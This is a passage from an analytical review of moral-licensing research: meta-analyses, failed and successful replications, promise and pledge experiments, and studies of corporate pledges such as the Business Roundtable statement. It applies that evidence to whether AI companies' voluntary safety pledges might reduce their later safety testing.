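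The selection model may correct too little. It assumes that the chance of publication changes at the usual significance threshold, but some licensing researchers had treated results that narrowly missed it as support for their hypothesis. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold to allow for this, the corrected effect fell to about 0.05 or less. They had not planned that analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main results.

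The two intervals overlap between 0.06 and 0.16. If both methods are roughly right, the true average is in that range, at most about half the original 0.31. The methods disagree mostly on North American studies, where PET-PEESE gave −0.13 and the selection model gave 0.31. For European studies, they gave 0.10 and 0.11.

### Including studies that did not predict licensing

Statistical corrections cannot make up for studies that the reviewers excluded. Both early meta-analyses included only experiments, or conditions within them, in which the researchers had predicted licensing. They excluded very similar experiments, run under other names since the 1960s, by researchers who expected a good deed to lead to more good deeds.

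Ferguson and colleagues instead looked for every experiment in which participants did, recalled or imagined something good and then had an opportunity to behave well or badly. They included experiments with random assignment and a control group, regardless of what the authors had predicted. They searched up to July 2022 and found 217 results from 31,242 participants. About a quarter of the results were unpublished.

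The overall average effect was g = 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ferguson and colleagues warn against reading much into this average because it combines two groups of studies with opposite results.

One group consists of foot-in-the-door experiments, in which a researcher makes a small request and then a larger one. In a 1979 example, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood than people who had not been asked to help. The average g across 37 results of this kind was −0.44, a substantial consistency effect. The average across 176 results from other experiments was 0.11 in the direction of licensing.

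Within those other experiments, the effect depended on which kind of later behaviour researchers measured. The average effect was 0.25 when participants had a chance to do something bad, such as cheating, and 0.03 when they had a chance to do something good, such as giving to charity. A good deed seemed to make people slightly more willing to misbehave but no less willing to help. That would matter for pledges, since a signer who puts in less effort is usually doing less of something good.

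Even the effect of 0.25 may not be real. When Ferguson and colleagues applied the same two corrections as Kuper and Bott, the estimate fell to −0.04 with one and 0.004 with the other. They advise against treating the corrected numbers as the true effect, but take them as a sign that it is smaller than 0.25. Their abstract calls licensing reliable, but that holds only for the uncorrected estimate.

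The foot-in-the-door effect held up better. PET-PEESE showed no sign of publication bias, and the selection model slightly increased the estimated effect, to −0.47. However, most of these studies are small and many are old, so unpublished failures are hard to trace. Ferguson and colleagues knew of no large modern replication.

Nobody knows why the two kinds of experiment produce such different results. Ferguson and colleagues point out that foot-in-the-door studies always involve helping, and the second request is always bigger than the first. A licensing experiment might instead move from imagined volunteering to a choice of dessert. Unpublished results may also help explain the difference. Before Monin and Miller named the opposite result in 2001, a researcher who found it in a foot-in-the-door study might have considered the experiment a failure and not published it.

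Ferguson and colleagues excluded studies of organisations' decisions and studies in which the second behaviour came in a later session. These averages therefore describe individuals within an hour or so of a good deed, not companies months after signing a pledge.

### Repeating the original experiments

A direct replication avoids many of these statistical problems. Researchers repeat an experiment as closely as they can, with more people, and report the result whatever it is.

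An early attempt to replicate moral licensing focused on a 2009 paper by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin. In one of the original experiments, students who wrote a story about themselves using positive words such as "generous" then pledged less to charity than students who used neutral words. In a related experiment, students imagined managing a factory. Manufacturers had agreed to run pollution filters 60% of the time, and the students said how much of the time they would run theirs. The effects were large, at 0.62 and 0.59, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. Even if the true effect had been 0.62, experiments of that size would have detected it only about 40% of the time.

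Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) repeated both experiments in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*. They tested 105 Dutch students on donations, 150 on the factory question, and 940 Americans online on both. Positive words did not lead to less generosity or cooperation than neutral words in any of the three replications. In the online version, people said they would run the filters 61% to 65% of the time on average, depending on the order of the questions, and the words made no difference. Pooling the three replications with the two originals gave a d of 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

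These results are not decisive. About half the participants in each study did not follow the writing instructions (some wrote about somebody else), although excluding them did not reveal any licensing. The laboratory studies were also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. In the first, only about 35 people wrote with positive words and 36 with neutral ones, so it had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect size of 0.31. The online study would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size, but it had slightly less than an even chance of detecting one of 0.15.

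In the online study, people who wrote about themselves with negative words gave more to charity than people who used neutral words, as if to make amends. This result makes it more likely that Conway and Peetz's comparison of good deeds with bad ones overstated licensing.

Rotella and Barclay repeated that comparison in 2020 in *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*. According to Ferguson and colleagues, people who recalled a good deed gave more than people who recalled a bad one or something neutral. This is moral consistency, the reverse of the original pattern.

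Attempts to repeat the environmental experiments have gone no better. Mazar and Zhong had reported that people who bought environmentally friendly products later cheated and stole more. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová found no such effect with 1,274 participants, as Kuper and Bott report. That experiment looked for licensing across domains, from shopping to honesty. A later preregistered study, *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021), repeated an experiment in which both acts were environmental, and its title gives the result. (Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they collect data, so they cannot adjust the analysis to suit the outcome.)

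The main successful replication is Many Labs 3, which repeated Monin and Miller's companion experiment with 3,134 participants and found a licensing effect of d = 0.15. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be about ±0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is the strongest single piece of evidence that licensing exists, and it suggests that the effect is less than half as large as the early meta-analyses indicated.

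Monin and Miller's main hiring experiment replicated less well. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated it online with 932 Americans, after reviewers had assessed their plan. On the ethnicity question, the effect was close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.08 depending on which participants they included. On the gender question, it was between −0.50 and −0.38, meaning that people who had already had the chance to hire a woman were less inclined than the control group to favour a man.

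Attitudes to women at work may have changed since 2001, or people may interpret the scenario differently now. Either change could explain why the gender result reversed while the ethnicity result disappeared. But if licensing depends this much on the decade and the wording, the original experiment is a poor basis for predictions about other settings.

### A random sample of the literature

Researchers tend to choose famous or suspicious experiments to replicate, so a run of failures might not be representative of the rest of the field. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing studies at random. Their 2024 slides, *Moral Licensing: An Empirical Audit and Review*, describe the project in less detail than a journal article would.

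The team started with 224 articles that earlier reviews had covered or that cited Blanken and colleagues' meta-analysis. Two people read each article and kept experiments that tried to induce licensing and could be run online. About 110 studies from 53 papers qualified. The team then drew papers in random order and assigned them to 22 doctoral students, each of whom replicated one study while another student checked the work. They preregistered every replication and recruited 2.5 times as many participants as the original study.

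Donnelly and colleagues later set one study aside because the meaning of its materials had changed over time. Some of the other studies predicted licensing in one condition and something different in another. The team counted each of these studies as two findings, for a total of 25.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Moral consistency | 4% | 20% |
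| Neither | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. The clearer one concerned dishonest reporting of income. Five findings showed consistency, three about charitable giving and two about the environment. Only five of the 25 replications reached the same statistical conclusion as the original, and in three of those five, neither study found an effect.

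Some of the replications that found no effect may have missed a small one. If the original studies had about 84 participants, the median that Ferguson and colleagues found, the replications would have had about 210. A study of that size detects an effect of 0.31 about 60% of the time, one of 0.15 about 19%, and one of 0.11 about 12%. Across 25 findings, those rates would produce about 15, five and three licensing results, respectively. Donnelly and colleagues got two at most. The calculation is rough, because it treats every finding as a simple comparison of two groups, but it makes an average effect of 0.31 very hard to believe, while one around 0.1 remains possible.

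The effects were in the same direction as the original in 64% of the replications. This is weak evidence for a real effect, because a share at least that high would occur by chance about 11% of the time if both directions were equally likely. The five consistency results are less likely to be due to chance, which should produce at most about one significant result in that direction.

Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online and excluded studies that needed participants to attend in person. They acknowledge that this is an important limitation. If licensing depends on other people being present, their method would have missed it.

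### Does licensing need an audience?

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) make the best case that licensing depends on being seen. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, they pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average effect was g = 0.65 in experiments where other people could see what participants did and g = 0.13 where nobody could.

After correction for publication bias, the average effect was 0.51 for observed participants and −0.01 for unobserved participants. The correction combines many statistical models, some that assume a real effect and some that assume none, and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. It also gives a Bayes factor, which is how many times as likely the data are with an effect as without one. This was 9.14 for observed participants and 0.11 for unobserved participants, so the data for the unobserved group were about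 nine times as likely if there was no effect.

Rotella and colleagues conclude that people license themselves mainly because they have shown others that they are good. They think this explains why so many online replications failed. A student in a laboratory may have an experimenter nearby, while someone filling in a survey at home usually has no audience, so moving experiments online may have removed the cause of the effect.

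This would account for many of the nulls, including most of those in Donnelly and colleagues' audit, but would not by itself explain the reversals. Without an audience, the effect should disappear, but Xiao and colleagues and Rotella and Barclay both found sizeable effects in the opposite direction. To explain those results, the theory needs a further assumption, for example that people who are alone are more influenced by a wish to stay consistent with what they have just done.

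The comparison is also correlational, because nobody randomly assigned the 115 experiments to have observers or not. Experiments with an audience probably differ from the others in many ways, such as when they were run, how many participants they had, and whether the participants were students. Publication bias could have inflated the results most in small studies with an experimenter in the room. The correction is meant to remove that bias, but Kuper and Bott's two methods gave −0.13 and 0.31 for the same North American studies, so a corrected figure of 0.51 calls for some caution. Coders also could not tell whether anyone was watching in 35 of the studies.

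Two of Blanken and colleagues' replications took place in a laboratory and still found no licensing. If the effect there had been 0.51, the chance of both studies missing it would have been only about one in eight. But the students worked at separate desks in one study and in separate cubicles in the other, so they may not have felt observed. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a simple difference between online and laboratory studies than against the idea that an audience matters.

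Experiments that directly varied the audience have given inconsistent results. Monin and Miller's small experiment found almost no difference. Ferguson and colleagues describe work by Kristofferson and others in which licensing occurred only when both acts were public, which fits the theory. They also describe the reverse. *Public integrity, private hypocrisy, and the moral licensing effect* (Greene and Low, 2014), an online survey, found licensing only when people considered doing something wrong in private. The replication of this study in Donnelly and colleagues' audit produced the marginal licensing result. Both the original and the replication were online, where Rotella and colleagues would expect no effect.

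These experiments may measure different things. If licensing works through reputation, somebody has to see the good deed, but it is less clear that the same person has to see the lapse. Greene and Low's participants considered imaginary wrongs, and telling them that an imaginary act was private does not change who is watching them take the survey. Ferguson and colleagues compared studies that presented both acts to the same audience with studies that presented each act to a different audience, and found no reliable difference (0.04 against −0.09). That comparison tests whether the same people need to see both acts, so it doesn't settle whether anyone needs to see them at all.

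A direct test could be fairly small. If the corrected figure of 0.51 is right, an experiment with an observer and 61 people in each group would detect licensing 80% of the time. To show that the observer makes the difference, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of good deed or no good deed and observer or no observer. With n people per group, the standard error of the difference between the two licensing effects would be about √(4/n), so detecting a gap of 0.52 with the same power would take 117 people per group, or 468 in total, about half as many as Xiao and colleagues recruited.

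## Does making a promise or signing a statement reduce what people do next?

Most licensing experiments start with a good deed people have already done or recalled, whereas an AI safety pledge is a promise. Experiments that start with a promise or a signature have more encouraging results. People who promise to do a particular thing usually do more of it than people who make no promise. The evidence that promises lower effort comes mainly from small studies, and in some of them the lapse was unrelated to the promise. Hardly any studies have tested whether people who keep a promise do less of something else.

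### Planning a good deed

*Prospective moral licensing* (2015), by Jessica Cascio and Ashby Plant of Florida State University, tests whether moral licensing can come from good deeds people only expect to do. In all four of its studies, participants who expected to do something good later, such as giving blood or helping with a fundraiser, showed more racial bias than control participants. Two studies measured biased decisions, and the other two measured biased attitudes.

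Pacific Standard's article *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today* describes the blood-donation study, which involved 94 undergraduates, none of them Black. The researchers asked some of them whether they would be willing to give blood at a drive in the next few weeks, and the 25 who said yes became the licensed group. Another 29 answered a question with no ethical content, and 27 went straight to the next task. Everyone then rated their agreement with 20 statements about Black people, some of them openly racist. The students who had agreed to give blood expressed significantly more prejudice than either other group.

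Cascio and Plant found the effect for overt prejudice as well as for ambiguous acts. They attribute it to moral credits because moral credentials should not be able to excuse an openly racist answer.

One reason for caution about the blood-donation study is selection. The three groups add up to 81, and the 13 missing students were presumably those who refused to give blood. If so, the licensed group contained only willing donors, while the other groups also included people who would have refused, so the groups no longer differed by chance alone. Willing donors are probably no more prejudiced than other people, so this may have made licensing harder to find.

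The other reason is that the groups were small. With 25 people in one and 27 in the other, a result is significant only if the observed d is about 0.55 or more. If the true effect were 0.31, the average in the first meta-analysis of licensing, a study of this size would detect it about one time in five. If the other three studies were about as small, all four would find a significant effect only about once in 600 attempts. Either prospective licensing is much stronger than ordinary licensing, which seems unlikely, or the published studies overstate the evidence for it.

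Even if the effect is real, it differs somewhat from the one people fear from AI pledges. The students who agreed to give blood behaved worse in an unrelated way before their donation was due, and nobody measured whether they later gave less blood than they otherwise would have. An equivalent for the Seoul commitments would be a company that behaved worse in some other respect between signing in May 2024 and publishing its safety framework by early 2025.

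In some experiments, people only imagined doing a good deed. *Licence to Kill* (Bryant and Hancox, 2022) describes a 2006 experiment by Khan and Dhar in which people who imagined helping a foreign student gave a smaller share of a $2 reward to charity. Clot and colleagues found in 2014 that imagining a good deed made people more likely to cheat for money. The donation result is closer to the worry about pledges because people did less of something good, but the participants had no promise to keep.

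### Telling other people about an intention

Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, in *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), studied the effect on the promised act itself. They start from self-completion theory, in which people committed to an identity, such as being a lawyer, look for symbols that show they have attained it. Reading law journals is one symbol, but having other people know that you intend to read them may be another. If the announcement already makes someone feel like a lawyer, they have less need to do the reading.

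This resembles the moral credits account, though it is not moral licensing in the strict sense, because studying law is not especially moral. An AI developer could presumably want to be known as a responsible company in the same way that a student wants to be a lawyer.

In three of the four experiments, German students stated an intention to study. The experimenter either read it in front of them or made clear that nobody would connect it with them. The researchers then measured how much work the students did.

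| Students analysed | Measure of effort | Intention noticed | Intention not noticed | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 psychology students | Days in the following week on which they acted on their intentions | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.60 |
| 30 law students | Minutes spent solving legal cases | 41.5 | 45.7 | 1.10 |
| 29 aspiring clinical psychologists | Minutes spent studying a film of a therapy session | 29.5 | 34.2 | 0.68 |

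In the third experiment, psychology students who did not want to become clinicians watched for about the same time whether or not the experimenter had noticed their intention. Among the aspiring clinicians, this made a difference only for the strongly committed, who watched for 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed and 39 minutes otherwise.

The fourth experiment tested the explanation. Some of the 24 law students told a small group what they intended to do for their careers, while the others rated pictures of landscapes. All the students then looked at five pictures of a judge, from small to large, and marked how much they felt like a jurist. Those who had announced their intentions gave an average rating of 4.2, compared with 3.1 for the others.

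These experiments are the best evidence that announcing an intention can reduce effort on the intended act, but they are not strong. The result for strongly committed clinicians has a d of 2.96, nearly ten times the early estimates for licensing, and the published statistics imply that it comes from about 13 people. The overall result for aspiring clinicians was significant only because Gollwitzer and colleagues used a one-sided test; a two-sided test would have missed the usual threshold. The result for the psychology students' week of studying barely reached that threshold and relied on self-reports.

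A larger experiment, Carleton University's *"Participate with a Friend" Study*, found the opposite. It recruited 239 pairs of students and asked one member of each pair to think of a goal. Half the pairs then talked about the goal, while in the other half the student kept it private. A week later, the students who had talked about their goals reported more effort, at 4.5 against 3.6 on the researchers' scale. The effect (d = 0.55) was almost as large as the one on the German psychology students.

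Only 95 of the 239 students with goals answered the follow-up survey. A student who had told someone about a goal and then done nothing might have been too embarrassed to reply, which would make talking look more useful than it was. Students also reported their own effort. Even so, the analysis included about twice as many people as the German study with the same one-week delay.

*Goals Out Loud* (2025) reports four studies with 1,035 participants and concludes that telling others about a goal helps people pursue it. The Hidden Brain newsletter *What to do when you have too many goals* appears to describe the same research, and reports that people who shared their goals worked harder, in some cases even when they got no additional help from others. The Carleton students also reported no additional help, so that experiment may be one of the four and should not be counted twice. In at least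 one study, people seem to have chosen whether to share their goals, and those who did may have been more motivated to begin with.

The results might differ because the listeners behaved differently. The German experimenter read the intention and moved on, and the students had no reason to expect a question about it later. The Carleton students talked with somebody who might ask how it was going. Binghamton University's *Publicly sharing a goal could help you persist after hitting failure* similarly reports that sharing a goal helped people keep trying after a failure only if they cared what others thought of them, and perhaps only when they got immediate feedback and had a lot to gain. No experiment here varied the listener's behaviour while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is a guess.

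### Petitions and token support

Licensing matters to charities because supporters who are asked to sign a petition or display a badge may feel they have done enough, and then donate or volunteer less. Critics call this kind of low-effort support slacktivism.

A 2014 study by Kristofferson, White and Peloza used token first acts, such as signing a petition, and found licensing only when both the first act and the later one were public. Ferguson and colleagues report that people did more afterwards when the token act was private. The finding about public acts is probably the laboratory result closest to the complaint that companies sign pledges for praise. Nobody else sees a private signature, so it may work mainly as evidence to the signers themselves that they care about the cause.

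Bryant and Hancox found no such effect in two online studies of British meat-eaters. They offered some participants a petition for one meat-free day a week in all public catering, then asked whether they would pledge to give up meat for a week. They asked the other participants only about the pledge.

In the first study, with 166 participants, those who signed the petition were about as likely to pledge as those who never saw it. Those who refused to sign were much less likely to pledge. In the second study, with 435 participants, the odds that a signer would pledge were 1.8 times the odds for the control group, and for people who refused they were 0.4 times the odds. (The odds are the chance of pledging divided by the chance of not pledging.)

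Selection could explain the apparent moral consistency in these comparisons, because only the offer of a petition was random and people who accept it tend to care more about the issue. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all people favour eating less meat, and that 70% of them would pledge, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 50% of a control group would pledge. If the favourable half sign the petition and 60% of them then pledge, signing has lowered their rate from 70% to 60%, which is licensing, but they still pledge more often than the control group.

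Bryant and Hancox recognised the problem, so in the second study they also measured attachment to meat and attitudes to the environment. After they adjusted for these and for age, income and similar characteristics, the odds for signers were 1.14 times those for the control group, too close to 1 to indicate an effect in either direction. The odds for people who refused were still only 0.41 times those for the control group.

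The second study also allows a comparison that avoids selection bias, between everyone offered the petition first, whether or not they signed, and everyone offered the pledge first. Pledging was slightly less common among those offered the petition first. The published test implies a gap of about five percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the study rules out a large licensing effect but not a modest one. A real gap might also have a cause other than licensing, because refusing the petition could have made people more inclined to refuse the pledge.

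Bryant and Hancox suggest that refusing a pledge may discourage later action more than agreeing encourages it, though attitudes they did not measure could also explain the difference. This possibility matters for company pledges because a campaign for signatures forces some companies to decline in public, and a company that has declined may feel bound to defend its decision.

The later act in these studies was only a pledge to go without meat. Nobody checked whether people kept it, so someone who signed the petition and felt they had done their part could have taken the pledge and ignored it.

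### Promises to do a particular thing

A pledge to act, unlike a petition, specifies what the person should do next. In most experiments on such pledges, people do more of what they promised.

*Promises on the go* describes two preregistered experiments with 406 German students at a university cafeteria. In the first, students received €4 and promised to pay back at least half. They faced no foreseeable penalty for breaking the promise, not even damage to their reputation. 63% kept it, while 22% returned money in a control group that simply chose whether to do so. The promise nearly tripled the proportion who paid.

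The second experiment gave people more time to lose interest. Students committed to putting a stamp, which the researchers provided, on a postcard and mailing it anonymously within a week. Of those who used the word "promise", 54% sent the card, compared with 52% of those who made the same commitment without that word. Calling a commitment a promise therefore seems to add little. Because both groups made a commitment, the experiment does not show how much the commitment itself added. Nearly half the students failed to do the trivial task they had agreed to do.

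Outside the laboratory, selection can make pledges look more effective than they are. Koessler and colleagues found in 2019 that taxpayers who promised to pay on time had already been more punctual than those who did not.

Alonso-Pauli, Balart and colleagues (2025), in *Using pledges to improve the effectiveness of environmental information campaigns*, avoided this problem by measuring the effect of being offered a pledge. They followed 1,519 participants in a campaign to promote food-waste sorting, using technology that recorded sorting as it happened. Offering a pledge raised participation by about five percentage points over more than four years, with a larger effect at first. The effect is small, but it concerns actual behaviour and lasted far longer than any licensing experiment. If signing had made people feel they had done their part, participation should have fallen.

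*Commitment and Behavior Change* (Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier findings on environmental commitments as mixed, but its meta-analysis found that commitments were effective overall. Publication bias could have inflated the average effect, as it did for licensing.

*Pledges counteract the boomerang effect in a sustainable showering intervention for children* reports an experiment with 1,121 primary-school children in Singapore. The children watched an educational show that set a goal of showering within five minutes. Those who had been taking longer cut their time, but those who had been taking less than five minutes lengthened theirs, so the show saved no water overall. Adding a written pledge, either private or public, counteracted the increase among children who had been taking shorter showers.

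The children who took longer showers probably treated five minutes as the normal length, rather than licensing themselves. An AI developer that already tests more than its competitors could likewise treat a new industry standard as the normal amount. It would then put in less effort than it otherwise would have, as it would with licensing. The Singapore result suggests that the standard reduces effort and that a pledge can help offset the reduction, but an AI pledge introduces both at once. The Seoul commitments may pose less of this risk because they let each company set its own thresholds and don't specify a common amount of testing.

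### How does an AI safety pledge compare?

AI pledges are public, which makes licensing more likely. Governments announced the White House and Seoul commitments and named the signers, so the companies had the kind of audience that Rotella and colleagues think licensing requires. Outsiders see much less of the testing that follows. If Kristofferson's result applies, licensing should be most likely in work that the same audience can see, such as published reports. Hong and colleagues' model instead implies that companies would cut back on work that only insiders see. Publicity is therefore a reason to worry about licensing, but an outside auditor can't use it to decide which work to check.

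Signing also requires little sacrifice. It commits a company to later expense, but the act itself takes little more than an executive's approval, and some signers were already doing part of what they promised. Ferguson and colleagues cite foot-in-the-door research in which larger first requests led to more consistency than smaller ones. This fits Gneezy and colleagues' argument that a good deed is more likely to license a lapse if it requires no sacrifice. Carrying out an AI pledge does require sacrifice, such as paying for outside testing or delaying a release, and making that sacrifice could encourage more of the same. On this reasoning, the risk of a lapse is greatest between signing and the first sacrifice.

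The main reason to expect less licensing from AI pledges is that they cover the same work people fear developers will neglect. The students in the blood-donation study lapsed in something other than what they had promised. A developer's promise to test its models is more like the pledges about repaying money or sorting food waste, because testing is both what it promised and what it might neglect. If it tests less, it has to explain a broken promise to anyone who notices.

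Gollwitzer and colleagues' experiments are the exception, because their students did less of exactly what they had said they would do. Those students didn't have to answer to anyone afterwards, whereas journalists and researchers check some AI companies' commitments. If the effect is real and applies to companies, it would be strongest at those that most want to be known for safety. An experiment on voters' prejudice led to the opposite prediction, that pledges do the most harm at companies that care least. Neither prediction has much evidence.

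In the pooled experiments, licensing appeared mainly when people had a chance to misbehave. Spending fewer hours on testing after a pledge is closer to doing less good than to misbehaving, so licensing should have little effect on it. Releasing a model that the company would otherwise have held back is harder to classify. It resembles a failure to help if the people responsible see it as an ordinary business decision with fewer precautions than usual, but it is closer to misbehaviour if they know that it puts others in danger.

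Any licensing effect probably also weakens over time. Cascio and Plant measured prejudice in the same session as the promise, and the longest test of announced intentions lasted a week. For years after signing, AI developers keep deciding how much to test. The food-waste study covers a comparable period and found the opposite of licensing, though its participants were sorting household rubbish and faced no commercial competition.

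These comparisons suggest that signing an AI pledge is more likely to increase the work it names than to reduce it. They provide much less evidence about work the pledge leaves out. For example, the waste-sorting technology recorded whether people sorted their waste, but not whether they drove more or turned up the heating.

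## What happened after companies in other industries signed pledges?

Companies that signed voluntary pledges in other industries have mostly behaved no better afterwards than similar companies that did not sign. In the chemical industry they may have behaved worse, and that case is the best evidence of licensing in whole companies. Elsewhere, selection explains the results at least as well as licensing does, because signers often already differed from other companies. Nobody has randomly assigned companies to sign a pledge, so researchers must find another way to estimate E₀, the effort a signer would have made without signing.

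### Does a company's good conduct license bad conduct?

A few studies test licensing in companies directly, although they study good works rather than pledges. *License to Ill* (2013), by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong, examined 49 Fortune 500 companies. Ormiston and Wong predicted that socially responsible conduct would earn a company's leaders moral credits, which they would then use to treat employees, customers or communities less well. They also expected the pattern to be stronger under chief executives who try to appear moral in public. The data supported both predictions. According to a University of California article by Nealon, companies committed roughly one harmful act for every five good ones.

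That ratio could arise without any licensing. In an invented example, a small company does five good things and one bad thing, while a company ten times its size does 50 and ten. Good conduct would then predict bad conduct simply because bigger companies do more of everything. Press coverage could have a similar effect. HuffPost reports that the researchers worked from books and newspaper clippings, and journalists who write often about a company will record more of both its good and its bad acts. A chief executive who advertises their morality may also attract reporters who look for lapses.

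The results may not apply to companies with less prominent leaders, because Ormiston and Wong included a company only if they had at least ten articles of about 1,000 words on its chief executive. The sample was also small, at 49 companies. If licensing were as strong in companies as the first meta-analysis found it to be in individuals (a d of 0.31, or a correlation of about 0.15), a simple correlation across that many companies would be statistically significant less than one time in five.

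In a much larger study, *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, Perkins and colleagues examined what companies do after they exceed their own social targets. They inferred each company's target from its past record and its peers' performance. Companies above the target later did less good or more harm, while companies below it improved. In a series of experiments, they also found the link between company and individual that a credits explanation requires. Managers' view of their company's image affected how moral they felt, which affected their decisions.

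The supplement, *Managerial Moral Self-Regulation and the Microfoundations of Corporate Social (Ir)Responsibility*, gives results for 7,412 company-years. When the target was based only on peers' performance, each point by which a company exceeded it was associated with a relative decline of about 0.12 points in its responsibility score over the following year and a rise of about 0.42 points in its irresponsibility score.

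Regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern. A company's score in any year reflects its usual conduct plus some luck, such as a year without accidents. If a fraction k of the typical gap between score and target is luck, then on average

change in score next year = −k × gap

A k of 0.12 would produce the observed decline in responsibility scores even if no manager felt licensed. Companies below target would improve for the same reason. Another test in the supplement used an index of reputational risk based on news reports and other public sources. Among companies whose risk was below their target, risk rose by about one point for every point of the gap. If the whole advantage disappears within a year, much of it may have been luck.

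Good performance led to a smaller decline at companies where more of the shares belonged to short-term investors, who leave managers less freedom over discretionary spending. This result is harder to attribute to luck, but it makes sense if the decline comes from managers' choices.

### Experiments with hired workers

Researchers can randomly assign workers when they act as the employer. For the field experiment in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. Telling them increased the number who shirked by 24%. For example, if 20 in 100 workers would have shirked anyway, about 25 would shirk after being told.

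Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes the design, using results from an earlier version with more than 3,000 workers. The workers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, transcribed images and received part of their pay in advance. They could cheat by keeping the money without finishing, or by reporting readable images as unreadable. Some read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. Cheating was most common when the message said the donation was made on the workers' behalf, which raised the number of cheats by 30% compared with no donation.

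Burbano and Chiles (2018) point out in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* that the main results in the earlier version were statistically significant only when the message about the donation included the phrase "on behalf of all workers". Workers may need to feel that a good deed is partly their own before it licenses them. If so, a safety pledge would be less likely to license engineers who see it as the chief executive's promise.

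List and Momeni also ran an experiment in which donations replaced part of the workers' wages. Cheating rose by 25% when the employer redirected 5% of the wage and by 53% when it redirected 29%. These figures are weaker evidence of licensing, since lower pay alone might make workers cheat more.

Burbano and Chiles found the opposite effect in a similar setting. They hired Mechanical Turk workers to make market-research calls and leave five voicemails. The workers had no reason to think anyone could check their reports, but the researchers owned the phone numbers and could compare the reports with the actual calls. Reading about the employer's social responsibility reduced false reports by about 0.65 calls per worker, and signing an honour code reduced them by 0.54. Doing both added little to the effect of either, and neither reduced false claims for bonuses.

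The honour code is the closest of these treatments to a pledge, and it made people more honest about the work it covered. A survey of about 200 full-time employees may explain this. They said they would feel worse about lying if their employer did good or if they had signed a code. There was no sign that the employer's good works made them feel they had done good themselves.

The two experiments suggest that a pledge could make employees more or less conscientious, depending on how managers present it. But neither tests whether a company neglects its own promises, since the workers who shirked harmed their employer, not the cause it supported.

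### The Business Roundtable statement

On 19 August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published the most closely studied corporate pledge of recent years. Its 181 signers committed to "deliver value" to all their stakeholders, including employees and communities. Since 1997 the association had held that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders.

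Signing took little effort. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) cites research by Bebchuk and Tallarita, which found that hardly any of the association's chief executives asked their boards for approval first. The statement also contained no targets. If Gneezy and colleagues are right that good deeds license lapses when they require no sacrifice, a pledge like this should be likely to license them.

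The pandemic soon gave the signers a chance to favour workers over shareholders. Tyler Wry, a management professor at the Wharton School, compared them with similar companies that had not signed. The Atlantic's *Beware of Corporate Promises* reports that signers paid out 20% more of their capital to shareholders in March and April 2020. In the first four weeks of the crisis, they were almost 20% more likely to announce layoffs or furloughs. They were also less likely to donate to relief efforts, give customers discounts or switch production to goods needed in the pandemic.

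The Atlantic suggests moral licensing as an explanation. Wry was more cautious, saying only that the findings were "not inconsistent" with psychological explanations and that he had not established a cause. He found no evidence for his initial suspicion that investors pressured signers to prove their loyalty to shareholders.

Wry's results, as reported, cover only what companies did after signing in August 2019. Without earlier data, they cannot show whether signing lowered the companies' effort (licensing) or whether companies already doing less were more likely to sign (selection).

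Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared 141 publicly traded signers with 3,961 other companies in 2018, the last full year before the statement, and in 2020, the first full year after it. Because most signers were very large, the researchers weighted the other companies to make the two groups comparable. Their method, entropy balancing, matched the groups on the average and spread of market value, profitability, debt and other financial characteristics.

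Leaving out the control variables, their main equation is

conduct = β₀ + β₁ × signer + β₂ × (signer × after signing)

"Signer" is 1 for a company that signed and 0 otherwise, and "after signing" is 1 for 2020 and 0 for 2018. The coefficient β₁ measures any standing difference between signers and their peers, which would include the effect of selection. β₂ measures any change in that difference after the statement. If conduct means breaking the law, licensing predicts a positive β₂ and moral consistency predicts a negative one.

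The standing difference between signers and their peers was large. Signers were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have received a federal penalty in a given year. About 54% of the companies in the balanced sample had one, which implies a rate of roughly 65% for signers and 44% for the others. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental violations. Signers' carbon emissions were no lower than their peers' and sometimes higher. Signers also spent more on lobbying and received more government subsidies.

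There was no reliable change after signing, in either direction. Comparing 2017–18 with 2020–21, to allow for the unusual first year of the pandemic, also showed no reliable change. The result supports selection over licensing, because signers had the worse record before they signed. It also fits decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy for show without changing its practices.

The study found no reliable change after signing, but with 141 signers it could easily have missed a rise or fall of five percentage points in the share of companies with a violation. Penalties also depend on inspectors, and federal environmental enforcement weakened over this period. This would affect the comparison only if enforcement changed more for signers than for their peers.

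The 59 companies that signed later, by November 2022, did not differ from non-signers, although the small number makes this uncertain. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that the original signers had stronger reasons to sign, since they could not know how the public would react. The earliest signers of the White House commitments, by contrast, tended to score best. The direction of selection evidently varies between pledges, so no single correction will work for all of them.

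Dammann and Lawrence's *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (2024) reports more favourable results. Signers were slightly more likely than other public corporations to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also scored higher on their treatment of employees and communities, human rights and use of resources. Their scores for employees and communities improved further in later years.

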